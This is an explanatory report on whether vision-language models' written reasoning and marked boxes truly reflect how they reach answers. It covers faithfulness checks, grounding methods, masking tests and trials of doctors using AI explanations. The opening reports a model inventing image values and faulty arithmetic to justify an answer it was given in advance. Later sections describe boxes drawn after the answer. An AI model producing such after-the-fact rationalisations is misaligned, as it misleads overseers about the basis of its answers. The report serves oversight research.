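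In the examples that Lv and colleagues show, a model given a target answer in advance wrote down values that weren't in the picture and did faulty arithmetic to reach that answer. The reasoning looks as if it led to the answer, even though the model was given the answer first. They give only examples, so we don't know how often this happens. An overseer would catch it by checking the values against the picture, but might miss it by only following the logic.

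A larger test measured how much hints can affect accuracy, but not how often the reasoning mentions them. GPT-4o's accuracy on MathVision rose from 33.5% to 69.9% with one kind of hint and to 83.2% with another. The paper describes the second as a change of format that adds no information. Formatting alone seems unlikely to add about 50 points on difficult mathematics, so the hints probably contained the answers.

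### A repair that needs no training

To improve the descriptions, Lv and colleagues change how a model computes its output instead of retraining it. Their method, SAGE, raises attention to the image tokens, particularly when that attention fades as the text grows longer. It also weakens the model's feed-forward layers, which hold much of what it learned in training, when they pull away from what attention has gathered from the image. Finally, it runs the model a second time with the most relevant parts of the picture covered, and compares the scores that the two runs give to each possible next word:

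$$L_{\text{final}} = L_{\text{full}} + 0.5\,\max(0,\ L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{covered}})$$

Here $L_{\text{full}}$ is a word's score with the whole image, and $L_{\text{covered}}$ is its score with the relevant parts hidden. A word gets a boost if hiding those parts lowers its score, so "red" should get a boost if the model bases the word on the red object, but not if it is guessing.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SAGE raised the share of described differences that were real from 29.5% to 33.7%, and a score for consistent descriptions from 38.2 to 43.8. Having the model revise its own output lowered both. SAGE did better than the alternatives tested, but about two thirds of the described differences were still wrong. SAGE also strengthens the direct path from the image to the answer. That may be a good trade if the text becomes more accurate, but it gives no reason to expect the answer to depend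 more on the text.

### Checking each statement against the image

The values invented to fit a supplied answer are the kind of error that a statement-by-statement check can find. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, use a VLM as a judge to do this. The judge first describes the image for its own use. It then splits the reasoning into steps and labels each one as perception, which makes a claim about the picture, or reasoning, which works from earlier claims. Only the perception steps get a second label, for whether they match the image. The main measure is

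$$\text{unfaithful perception rate} = \frac{\text{perception steps that don't match the image}}{\text{all perception steps}}$$

Despite its name, this check measures accuracy, meaning whether what the text says about the picture is true. Reasoning can pass it and still fail a planted-cue test, which checks whether the text left out a cause, or the reverse. Uppaal and colleagues note that the model could still bypass its written reasoning.

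To see whether the judge could be trusted, two people labelled the reasoning for 300 questions, and the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best judge, agreed with them at 0.93 on which steps were perception but only at 0.69 on whether those steps matched the image. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, was nearly as good at 0.66. Asking Claude to explain its labels lowered its agreement to 0.65. I would trust such a judge to compare models over many answers more than to clear a single statement about a scan. <!-- -->

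The researchers also tried to repair the reasoning. When a detector finds a false perception step, the model rewrites that step, up to a retry limit, and continues from the corrected text. These are the results for ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on the perception benchmark MMVP:

| Detector | Perception steps that don't match | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
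| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

Without any repair, more than nine in ten perception steps passed the check, yet almost two thirds of the answers were wrong. Repair with either of the two strongest detectors produced about equally accurate text, but the answers improved with one and got worse with the other. Accurate text is evidently not enough for a right answer on these questions. Some of the apparent gain in text accuracy may also come from the choice of judge. Claude 4 Sonnet did the scoring, and a step rewritten until it passes one Claude model's check is likely to pass another's.

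### Where written reasoning helps and where it harms

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, compared direct answers with step-by-step answers on 12 kinds of task. They used 14 general-purpose models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and separately compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. The average effects of reasoning step by step were clearest on these tasks:

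| Task | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1% |
| Questions about several images | +4.9% |
| Science | +2.9% |
| Questions needing outside knowledge | −3.3% |
| Locating an object in the picture | −4.6% |
| Counting objects | −4.8% |

On logic puzzles and algorithmic problems, larger models tended to benefit from step-by-step reasoning, while smaller ones often did worse with it. When given several images, models tended to describe each one and then reason from the descriptions, which is at least how an overseer would hope they use the text.

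If reasoning doesn't change a model's accuracy, there is little reason to assume that its answers depend on the reasoning. But if the model counts correctly when it answers directly and incorrectly after reasoning, the reasoning probably affected the answer. Accuracy is still a rough guide, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others, and a change in accuracy could come from either what the text says or the extra computation used to write it.

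Jin and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to vision. They split mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions that needed either the picture or only text, and models scored about 20% lower on the visual ones. They also divided each trace into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark expressions of doubt about the reasoning and about the reading of the image. Doubts about the reasoning peaked around the middle, while doubts about the image declined steadily from the start. A misreading that is not caught in the opening steps is thus unlikely to be corrected later.

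Covering essential parts of the image with a mosaic made the models express more doubt of both kinds, but they still seldom declined to answer. If the reasoning says that a label is illegible and the answer depends on that label, a reader can infer that the answer is at least partly a guess.

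## Boxes and points as evidence: models that mark what they refer to

A sentence such as "three people are holding umbrellas" doesn't identify the three people, so a reader who counts four can't tell which one the model missed. Some VLMs therefore mark the objects they mention with boxes or points, which a person can overlay on the picture to check the description.

### How a language model writes a location

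A language model writes a location as numbers in its text. A box usually takes four numbers, two for its top-left corner and two for its bottom-right corner, and a point takes two. The numbers often refer to a fixed scale instead of pixels, because pictures differ in size. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1,000 in both directions. One of the paper's models marked a brown chair with [0, 2, 204, 670]. In a picture 1,500 pixels wide and 1,000 pixels high, that box would span pixels 0 to 306 across and 2 to 670 down.

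Other models use fractions between 0 and 1, and the four numbers don't always mean the same thing. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the box for a paper plate as [0.530, 0.523, 0.268, 0.173]. The third number is smaller than the first, so it must be the plate's width rather than its right edge. Anyone who draws these boxes has to know which format the model uses.

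When a model writes coordinates as text, the usual training objective treats each number like any other piece of text and doesn't account for 205 being much closer to 204 than 904 is. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *VGR*, therefore added a small network that predicts the four coordinates as continuous values, with a penalty that grows with the distance from the correct box. This raised their model's score on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, from 65.5 to 67.7.

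Shikra, a 2023 model, wrote coordinates as ordinary numbers in its replies. The 2024 dataset Visual CoT added a single box around the region needed for the answer, according to *VG-CoT* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Molmo, also from 2024, learned to point at objects and could count them by placing a point on each. Newer models mark several objects as they reason.

### Intersection over union

The standard measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

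$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area covered by either box}}$$

Suppose the correct box runs from (0, 0) to (10, 10) and the model's box from (5, 0) to (15, 10). Each has an area of 100. They share an area of 50, so together they cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150, and the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. Researchers often count a box as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, so this one fails. If the model's box were off by 3 units instead of 5, the IoU would be 70/130, or 0.54, and it would pass.

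A box with a low IoU can still be useful to a person. A box twice as wide and twice as high as the object can contain all of it and score only 0.25. A point counts as correct if it falls inside the object's outline.

### Training a model to mark what it mentions

Zhang and colleagues needed reasoning with correct marks in it, and they built a pipeline to produce it from existing questions about counting and spatial relations:

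1. A large VLM answers each question with written reasoning, and the researchers keep the reasoning only if the answer is right.
2. A language model lists the objects that the reasoning needs, each with a name and some context, such as "red car" and "in the back row".
3. An agent finds each object in the picture. The agent is a VLM that operates SAM3, a segmentation model that takes a short noun phrase and outlines the matching objects. The agent compares the outlines with the picture, rewords the phrase if the object is missing, and selects the outlines that fit. It can't write coordinates itself.
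4. A language model inserts empty tags where the reasoning mentions the objects, and a program fills in the coordinates from the outlines.

The program makes the box version by drawing a rectangle around the outline, and the point version by taking the point inside the outline that is farthest from the edge. The pipeline produced 19,909 pieces of reasoning with 107,613 marks.

The researchers first trained Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, to imitate this reasoning and then used reinforcement learning with the following reward:

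$$R = \mathcal{N}\left(r_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{think}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{tag}} + r_{\text{length}}\right) + 0.5\, \mathcal{N}\left(r_{\text{ground}}\right)$$

The first bracket rewards a correct answer and the correct format for the reasoning and tags, and deducts a point if the response reaches the length limit. The grounding reward, $r_{\text{ground}}$, scores the marks. $\mathcal{N}$ puts the two parts on a comparable scale within each training batch.

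To compute the grounding reward, a small VLM first matches the model's marks to the objects on the saved list, because the model may call a "mug" a "cup". Box marks then score their IoU with the correct boxes. Point marks score

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the objects with a point on them, $FP$ the surplus or misplaced points, and $FN$ the objects without a point. If there are four mugs and the model puts points on three of them and a fourth point on the kettle, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Two points on the same mug earn credit only once.

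The reward doesn't penalize marks that match nothing on the saved list, apart from a cap on the total number. Zhang and colleagues chose this because the list is incomplete and the model may find other useful evidence. But this also means the reward doesn't discourage the model from marking an object that isn't there, unless the matching model pairs it with a listed one.

### What the marks added

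The researchers also trained a version of the model on the same reasoning without any marks. This is the accuracy on two counting benchmarks and two spatial ones:

| Gemma3-4B | TallyBench | CountQA | EmbSpatial | MultihopSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 9.9% | 49.1% | 22.7% |
| Reasoning without marks | 21.7% | 4.3% | 20.5% | 4.8% |
| Boxes, no grounding reward | 37.2% | 10.7% | 57.6% | 34.9% |
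| Boxes and grounding reward | 38.8% | 11.2% | 59.9% | 37.7% |
| Points, no grounding reward | 39.0% | 12.3% | 60.3% | 37.0% |
| Points and grounding reward | 39.3% | 11.7% | 60.9% | 37.0% |

The models with marks did far better than the one without, but the model without marks had become worse than it was before training. Its responses got steadily shorter during reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tags kept training stable by giving the other versions a structure. If so, the marks helped by preventing a training failure, and the comparison doesn't show that pointing at objects improves reasoning.

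Comparing the marked models with the original Gemma3-4B has a different problem, because the original was not trained on these kinds of questions. Gemma3-27B wasn't either. The smaller box model beat it on MultihopSpatial by 37.7% to 30.9%, but part of its training data came from that benchmark's training set.

The clearest comparison between boxes and points comes from the grounding reward, which improved the box model on all six benchmarks, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. It made no consistent difference to the point model, perhaps because moving a point within an object doesn't change the score, so the reward gives less guidance. Points worked slightly better than boxes for counting, which requires the model to tell objects apart but not to find their edges.

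These are all measures of right answers. Zhang and colleagues didn't move a mark to see whether the answer would change.

### Feeding the marked region back to the model

In Zhang and colleagues' design, a mark can influence the answer only as a few numbers in the text. VGR also gives the model image data from the marked region. The system stores a detailed map of image vectors, and whenever the model finishes writing a box, the system inserts the vectors for that region into the sequence as additional image tokens. These tokens have finer detail than most of those the model received at the start. This is close to requesting a crop, which a later section covers.

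A misplaced box now matters more because it gives the model detail from the wrong part of the picture. But the model still has the original image tokens, so it can answer without relying on the box. As with a crop, an overseer can see which region the model selected but not what information it used from that region.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the returned vectors help a little. On ChartQA, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.7 with them and 66.2 without them, while the baseline without this training scored 58.7. On MMStar, the general benchmark from earlier, the corresponding scores were 41.7, 39.7 and 37.2. The returned vectors therefore account for only a small part of the ChartQA gain. Most of it probably came from the written reasoning, since the score fell to 59.6 when the researchers removed that instead.

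Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether the model without returned vectors still wrote boxes. They describe it in one place as having no grounding and in another as writing boxes without getting the vectors back, but they report the same scores under both descriptions.

### Three things to ask about a box

A box can fail as evidence in different ways, so an overseer has three things to find out:

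- whether the box is on the object that the text names;
- whether the region contains the evidence that the question calls for;
- whether the answer depended on it.

The first is the easiest to measure. Lim and colleagues trained two LLaVA models to cite boxes in their reasoning and compared the boxes with labels from automatic detectors. On a detection score out of 100 that accepts boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, the larger model averaged 48.7 overall but only 32.4 on questions about text in the picture. With a stricter threshold of 0.75, its average fell to 33.6. Even after training, many boxes were inaccurate, especially on small lettering, where a misplaced box can leave out the relevant word.

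Their training also shows that reasoning with boxes can become more convincing without becoming more reliable. GPT-4o's rating of LLaVA-1.5-13B's reasoning rose from 76.2 to 87.3, but among the responses whose reasoning GPT-4o rated highly, the share with a right answer fell from 69.7% to 66.2%. That share rose for the other three models. GPT-4o had also written the reasoning in the training data, so the higher ratings may only reflect similarity to its own style.

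A box can be on the object that the text names and still be the wrong evidence. Suppose a boy holds a blue umbrella, a woman holds a red one, and someone asks what colour the boy's is. If the model writes "the umbrella is red" and draws an accurate box around the woman's umbrella, the box and the text agree, but both refer to the wrong umbrella.

Measuring how often this happens requires people to mark the evidence for each question. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025) had annotators do this for about 1,500 questions from 15 benchmarks in *DeFacto*. Two existing models, DeepEyes and GRIT, gave right answers with wrong boxes on 11.0% and 11.6% of the questions. Xu and colleagues trained their own model to select the right regions, and its rate was 5.6%. Since 60.8% of that model's answers were right, about one in eleven of its right answers came with a wrong box. The true share could be somewhat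 different because the published categories don't account for roughly 16% of the model's responses.

GRIT marked the correct box but gave the wrong answer on 30.1% of the questions, compared with less than 2% for the other two models. A model can mark the right place and still misread what is there.

### How often right answers come with right boxes

Wu and colleagues combined the two checks in a single score. They asked 12 VLMs 994 questions and had each model give its answer first and then a box around the object it had asked about or identified. Consistency is the share of cases with both right among those with at least one right:

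$$\text{consistency} = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{answer only}} + n_{\text{box only}}}$$

They found low consistency for most models and concluded that the answers often aren't based on what the models see. But a model that draws boxes badly will score low whatever its answers are based on. The last column below, calculated for this report from the published rates for each type of question, shows the consistency expected if right answers and right boxes were independent.

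| Model | Right answers | Right boxes | Consistency | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 75.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 15.6% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 67.0% | 47.2% | 42.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8% | 39.6% | 39.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1% | 64.3% | 56.8% | 51.2% |

LLaVA-OneVision-72B's consistency is almost exactly at chance level, so its boxes are almost no help in telling which of its answers are right. For the other three models, a model's boxes are weakly related to whether its answers are right.

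The link between locating an object and answering a question about it is stronger when the two are nearly the same task. When asked to name an object at a described location, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a consistency of 59.1%, against about 44% expected by chance. On yes/no questions, it did no better than chance.

Wu and colleagues then trained LLaVA-7B on about 23,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning that includes boxes. Its consistency rose from 10.1% to 58.1%, mostly because it learned to draw boxes at all. Box accuracy rose from 9.8% to 63.3%, and at that accuracy, consistency would be about 52% even if the answers and boxes were unrelated.

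Even high consistency wouldn't show that the answer depended on the box. A model that finds the plate easily will probably mark it correctly and get its colour right, without using the mark to determine the colour.

### Hiding the evidence or changing what it supports

Masking tests cover part of the picture to check whether a model depends on it. Xu and colleagues covered the regions their annotators had marked, then counted how often each model declined to answer. In a second test, they replaced the whole picture.

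| Model | Declined, evidence covered | Declined, picture replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| GRIT | 46.1% | 46.3% |
| DeFacto | 64.1% | 61.4% |

DeFacto has an advantage here because it was the only model trained to decline when the evidence is missing. In some training pictures, the researchers covered the evidence, rewarded the model for answering "unknown" and penalised it for anything else. The penalty was largest for the right answer, which the model could only have guessed. In other pictures, they covered irrelevant regions so that the model wouldn't learn to say "unknown" whenever it saw a mask. DeFacto still gave an answer to more than a third of the questions after the picture had changed completely.

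Xu and colleagues take the results to confirm that DeFacto's right answers depend on the visual evidence. The results support this to the extent that the model declined to answer when the region was covered. But a model that ignored its own box and read the region directly from the image tokens would pass the same test, because covering the region hides it from that path too. The test shows whether the answer depends on that part of the image, but an overseer who relies on the displayed box also needs to know whether the answer depends on the box.

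*Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) keeps the image the same and changes which object the evidence describes. The researchers give a model an additional observation, such as a view of one umbrella, and measure how much this changes the probability of each possible answer. They then switch both the question and the observation from the boy's umbrella to the woman's. If the model uses the evidence properly, the observation should now raise the probability of "red" instead of "blue".

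Suppose the observation of the boy's umbrella raises the probability of "blue" from 50% to 70%. After the switch to the woman's umbrella, "red" rises from 30% to 40%, and "blue" falls to 54%. "Red" has gained 10 points, half of the original 20-point gain, so the transfer is 0.5. "Blue" is still 4 points above where it started, a fifth of that gain, so the leakage is 0.2. Ideally, transfer would be 1 and leakage 0.

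The researchers tested four published models that use regions or crops in their reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-R³ | 72.5% | 0.413 | 0.274 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 71.0% | 0.427 | 0.253 |
| DeepEyes | 75.1% | 0.462 | 0.283 |
| TreeVGR | 74.0% | 0.497 | 0.308 |

The transfer and leakage figures cover only the questions on which the first observation had helped, about half of the 707 for which a switch was possible. TreeVGR, whose training rewarded accurate boxes, had the highest transfer but also the highest leakage and the strongest reaction to irrelevant evidence. Observations that came from the wrong object or were mismatched in some other way shifted an average of 19% of the probability between answers in the worst case for each question.

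The true transfer may be lower than this. The starting probabilities come from the original question, and the model can see both umbrellas in the full picture, so asking about the woman could raise the probability of "red" without any help from the observation. A version with a fixed question avoids this problem, but its published results cover only the add-on modules the researchers built themselves.

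The accuracy of those modules can be a poor guide to how they use evidence. One of them, RIVET, records which object each observation came from. When the researchers shuffled these records, accuracy fell only from 71.3% to 71.0%, but transfer fell from 0.651 to 0.296. On the smaller test set, another module was slightly more accurate than RIVET (84.6% against 83.3%), but its transfer was only 0.072.

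### What a box can show and what it can't

A box is easier to check than a sentence because it marks one place, while a phrase like "the mug near the window" might fit two mugs. A person can check a box at a glance, and if someone has marked the correct region, a program can compare the two with simple arithmetic. Judging whether a written statement matches a picture is harder, and the best automatic judge in Uppaal and colleagues' tests agreed only moderately well with people.

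Points are particularly useful for counting. If a model marks four mugs and answers "four", a reader can confirm that each point is on a mug, but still has to search the rest of the picture for any mugs the model missed.

Absence is hard to mark for the same reason. The evidence that a street has no cars is the whole street. Global properties such as blur, lighting or the time of day have no specific location either. Zhang and colleagues tell their models not to mark anything when a question doesn't depend on a specific region, and Xu and colleagues' format allows an empty box. Both approaches are sensible, but they leave the overseer with only the text.

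A model can mark objects but not the relation between them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, their model had to find the blue object closest to a brown chair. It marked the chair and a blue mug, described the chair as being in the background, and chose the mug. The two boxes overlap in the picture, but that doesn't establish how far apart the objects are in the room. The model also didn't mark any other candidates, so a reader can't see what it compared the mug with.

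The claim that decides the answer often has no box. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the question is whether the stuffed animal in a child's hand is a bear. The reasoning gives coordinates for the child, the hand and the toy, but none for its conclusion that the toy is a bear. Readers can use the coordinates to find the right toy and judge for themselves, but the coordinates don't show what the model based its judgment on.

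### Boxes drawn after the answer

When a model answers first and draws the box afterwards, the box can't have contributed to the answer. It can still help a reader check the answer, but the model may just have chosen a region that fits it.

Wu and colleagues also tried the opposite order, with the box before the answer. InternVL2.5-38B's share of correct boxes rose from 47.2% to 59.8%, while its share of correct answers fell from 67.0% to 61.4%. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, correct boxes rose from 39.6% to 75.4%, but correct answers fell from 74.8% to 9.6%. A drop that large probably means the model often failed to give an answer in the required form, a problem Wu and colleagues noticed with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL.

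Putting the box first doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. In another of their examples, InternVL2.5-78B marked the wrong region and then answered correctly anyway. An overseer can spot this because the box is wrong, but with a correct box the response would have looked well supported. The model may also have settled on its answer before it wrote the first coordinate, as Sánchez Villegas and colleagues found for many answers with written reasoning.

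The training data may encourage this. Zhang and colleagues added the marks to reasoning that another model had already finished, so the marks played no part in reaching the answer. Lim and colleagues went further and gave GPT-4o the correct answer before it wrote the reasoning. A model trained on such examples learns what well-marked reasoning looks like, and it may also learn to rely on the marks, but the examples don't require it to.

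Editing the coordinates can test this. In the example with the brown chair, one could replace the mug's box with the box of another blue object, leave the picture unchanged, and let the model continue from the edited box.

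## Medical images: expert-marked regions and whether they help doctors catch errors

Another way to edit a box is to replace it with a correct one, but for medical scans a doctor has to mark the right region first. In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had doctors mark and describe about 12,000 brain images, then gave a model the doctors' steps in place of its own and recorded how its diagnoses changed.

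### What the doctors marked

The images are slices from MRI scans of 64 people in a public dataset on Alzheimer's disease. Three doctors from different institutions chose the slices. Each example follows a fixed sequence:

1. boxes around regions that the disease often affects, such as the area around the hippocampus;
2. a short description of what is visible there, such as shrinkage or widened grooves;
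3. a grade on a standard scale, for example from 0 to 4 for shrinkage of the inner temporal lobe;
4. a diagnosis of no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia.

Linguists then corrected machine translations into 15 other languages. The translations brought the dataset to more than 700,000 question-answer pairs but added no new scans.

The paper reports 100% agreement between the doctors, but the researchers kept an annotation only if at least two of the three doctors agreed on it. The figure therefore follows from the procedure and doesn't measure how often doctors would disagree about a new scan. The workload figures are also hard to reconcile. At the stated five minutes per slice, one doctor would need 1,000 hours for 12,000 slices, but the paper's time budget for all three is 600 hours.

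A larger concern is that the 1,542 test images come from only nine people. A difference of five percentage points is about 77 images, less than half the average number per patient, so small differences between models could reflect the peculiarities of one patient's brain.

Le-Duc and colleagues trained several VLMs to write the coordinates, description, grade and diagnosis in that order. ExGra-Med, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, reached 60.4% accuracy on the diagnosis, compared with 49.4% when trained on diagnoses alone. Always choosing the most common diagnosis would give about 36%.

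They also trained models on boxes and descriptions that GPT-4.1 produced after being given the correct diagnosis. For one slice where the doctors saw only a widened fissure, GPT-4.1 described a lesion pressing on the surrounding brain. Medical models trained on this material scored 4 to 5 points lower than those trained on the doctors' work, but higher than those trained on diagnoses alone. Better diagnoses after training on written reasoning therefore don't prove that the reasoning is medically sound.

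### Replacing the model's steps with the doctors'

After training, ExGra-Med's own boxes were poor. Their average overlap with the doctors' boxes, measured as IoU, was only 0.25. Le-Duc and colleagues then supplied the doctors' steps at test time and let the model write the rest:

| Steps supplied by the doctors | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Boxes, as coordinates in the text | about 62% |
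| Boxes and descriptions | 99% |

Most of the boxes had been badly placed, but correcting them made little difference, so an overseer who fixed one could seldom expect the diagnosis to improve.

The image stayed the same, so adding the doctors' descriptions must have corrected at least 37 of every 100 diagnoses. This shows that the model depends on the text even when it has the image, which a description-only test cannot show.

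The training method probably explains much of this. During training, the model always predicted the diagnosis from the image together with the doctors' own description and grade. If that text nearly determines the diagnosis, the model can most easily learn to infer the diagnosis from the text, and training does little to make it use the image directly. In normal use, the model relies in the same way on its own descriptions, which are much less reliable.

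The doctors' descriptions seem to nearly determine the diagnosis. In the example with the widened fissure, the doctors also noted no shrinkage and no widening of the nearby fluid space. On the 0-to-4 scale, a mildly widened fissure with no other change is the definition of grade 1. Some patients also have different diagnoses on different slices, although dementia is a condition of the person, so the labels may partly record what is visible in each slice, as the descriptions do. Le-Duc and colleagues conclude that diagnosis becomes almost trivial once the description is right. That may be true of these labels but not of diagnosis in a clinic, where doctors also use a patient's history and memory tests.

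All the substitutions replaced the model's text with correct text, so they didn't test the effect of a false description, such as one of severe shrinkage placed beside a healthy scan. If the model still gave the right diagnosis in that test, the 99% would partly reflect cases where text and image agreed.

### Coordinates in the text or a highlight on the image

Le-Duc and colleagues also compared two ways of giving the model the regions doctors had marked. The model got 62% of diagnoses right when the regions were given as coordinates in the text, and 73% when they were highlighted on the image. They report that the model made little use of the coordinates and often described anatomy that didn't match them, whereas with highlights its descriptions referred to the marked abnormalities.

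The highlights help through the direct path, because they change the image tokens. The result shows that the model diagnoses better when directed to the right place, but not that it relies on the boxes it writes. Reaching 73% also requires a doctor's boxes for each new scan. The model's own boxes have an overlap of 0.25, so highlighting them could direct it to the wrong place. Because doctors drew their boxes around signs of disease, the boxes' size or position might also reveal part of the diagnosis. Highlighting regions taken from another patient would have tested for that.

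Another experiment changed the boxes during training:

| Boxes in the training examples | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| The doctors' boxes | 60.4% |
| Boxes from other images | 55.4% |
| No boxes | 44.4% |

Most of the 16-point gain from boxes remained when the boxes belonged to other images, which weakens Le-Duc and colleagues' conclusion that accurate boxes are critical. One possible reason is that brains in standard scans look alike, so a box from another patient may still land near the right region. The coordinates may also have made training more stable regardless of their content, as the tags seem to have done for Zhang and colleagues. The model without boxes did worse than the one trained on diagnoses alone, which suggests something went wrong in its training.

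To tie the descriptions more closely to the regions, the researchers added a penalty during training. Let $c$ be the average of the model's internal vectors over the words of the description, and $v$ the vector of an image token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\ m + \overline{\cos(c, v_{\text{outside}})} - \overline{\cos(c, v_{\text{inside}})}\right)$$

The bars denote averages over the image tokens outside and inside the doctors' boxes. The penalty is zero once the description is more similar to the marked region than to the rest of the image by a margin $m$. Together with a second penalty that keeps descriptions of different diagnoses apart, it raised accuracy from 60.4% to 62.5%. With nine test patients, that change is too small to support a firm conclusion. Similar vectors don't guarantee that the model used the region when it wrote the description.

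### Doctors who see boxes beside the advice

Marked regions are also meant for doctors, who might use them to catch the model's mistakes. A 2024 randomised trial in the journal Radiology tested two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. One group of doctors saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found them similar.

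The 220 participants were physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters were residents. Each read eight X-rays, first alone and then with the advice, which they could accept, modify or reject. The researchers had prepared the advice themselves to imitate a good AI system. It was right on six of each doctor's eight cases and wrong on two.

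| | Boxes | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis after right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnosis after wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Doctors accepted advice faster when it came with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. There is no sign that boxes made wrong advice easier to reject. The small difference in accuracy after wrong advice could easily be chance, and the trial had too few readings with wrong advice to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

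Over all the readings, doctors were right 75.7% of the time with boxes and 70.7% with similar cases (calculated here from the published counts). A hospital with a reliable AI system might therefore reasonably prefer boxes, but they offer no such benefit to an overseer who wants doctors to catch the system's errors.

A box shows a doctor where to look, but the mistake is often in identifying what is there. In one case, the patient had fluid in the lungs, but the advice was pneumonia. Both can appear as a pale area on an X-ray, so a box around that area fits either diagnosis. The effect of boxes may vary from case to case. When the X-ray was normal but the advice was pneumonia, 6 of 28 doctors shown boxes got the diagnosis right, compared with 11 of 28 shown similar cases. When the patient had a rib fracture but the advice was a nodule, 6 of 27 doctors shown boxes were right, compared with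 2 of 31 shown similar cases.

The trial also varied the confidence percentage shown with the AI's advice. When the advice was correct, radiologists benefited from boxes only if the stated confidence was low, while the other doctors benefited only if it was high. But the researchers had drawn tighter boxes for the high-confidence advice, so the doctors may have been responding to how tight the boxes were rather than to the percentage.

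### Boxes compared with a bare answer

The 2024 trial had no group that received advice without an explanation. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison in a small pilot study, and its findings are more favourable to boxes. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. The AI advice was again simulated, and it was wrong for 12 of the 90 X-rays.

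| Error by the radiologists | No AI | Wrong advice, no box | Wrong advice, session with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer that the advice called normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Followed up a healthy patient that the advice called abnormal | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

The fall in missed cancers was statistically significant, but it occurred on images without a box, because the system drew boxes only when it reported something abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the images the system called normal. When the system drew a box around a suspicious area in a healthy patient, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

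The session with boxes also came last every time, so the radiologists had already read every X-ray three times. The figures for missed cancers come from four images, or 20 readings per session. The study gives some reason to think that boxes can help radiologists work more carefully, but little reason to think that radiologists can spot a false alarm by looking at a box.

Wrong advice can mislead even experienced radiologists. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

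### Written reasoning in place of boxes

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested written explanations from a real model, GPT-4, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short case description and at least one CT or MRI image.

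Radiologists with the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone and 7.2 points more often than those with the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning, which they say helped the radiologists recognise errors. The rates at which radiologists adopted GPT-4's diagnosis only partly support that. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations, and for the ranked list the figures refer to its first diagnosis:

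| | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Adopted a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning was much safer than the ranked list. Compared with the short answer, it led doctors to accept more correct diagnoses but did not visibly help them reject wrong ones. The chest X-rays showed the same pattern, with boxes instead of text. The comparison between formats is rough because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different patients in each format, and only four of the 20 step-by-step diagnoses were wrong.

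Part of the 7.2 points may also come from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a short answer. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice and explanation were correct. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which all formats were equally right or wrong, though this excluded many cases where advice could matter most.

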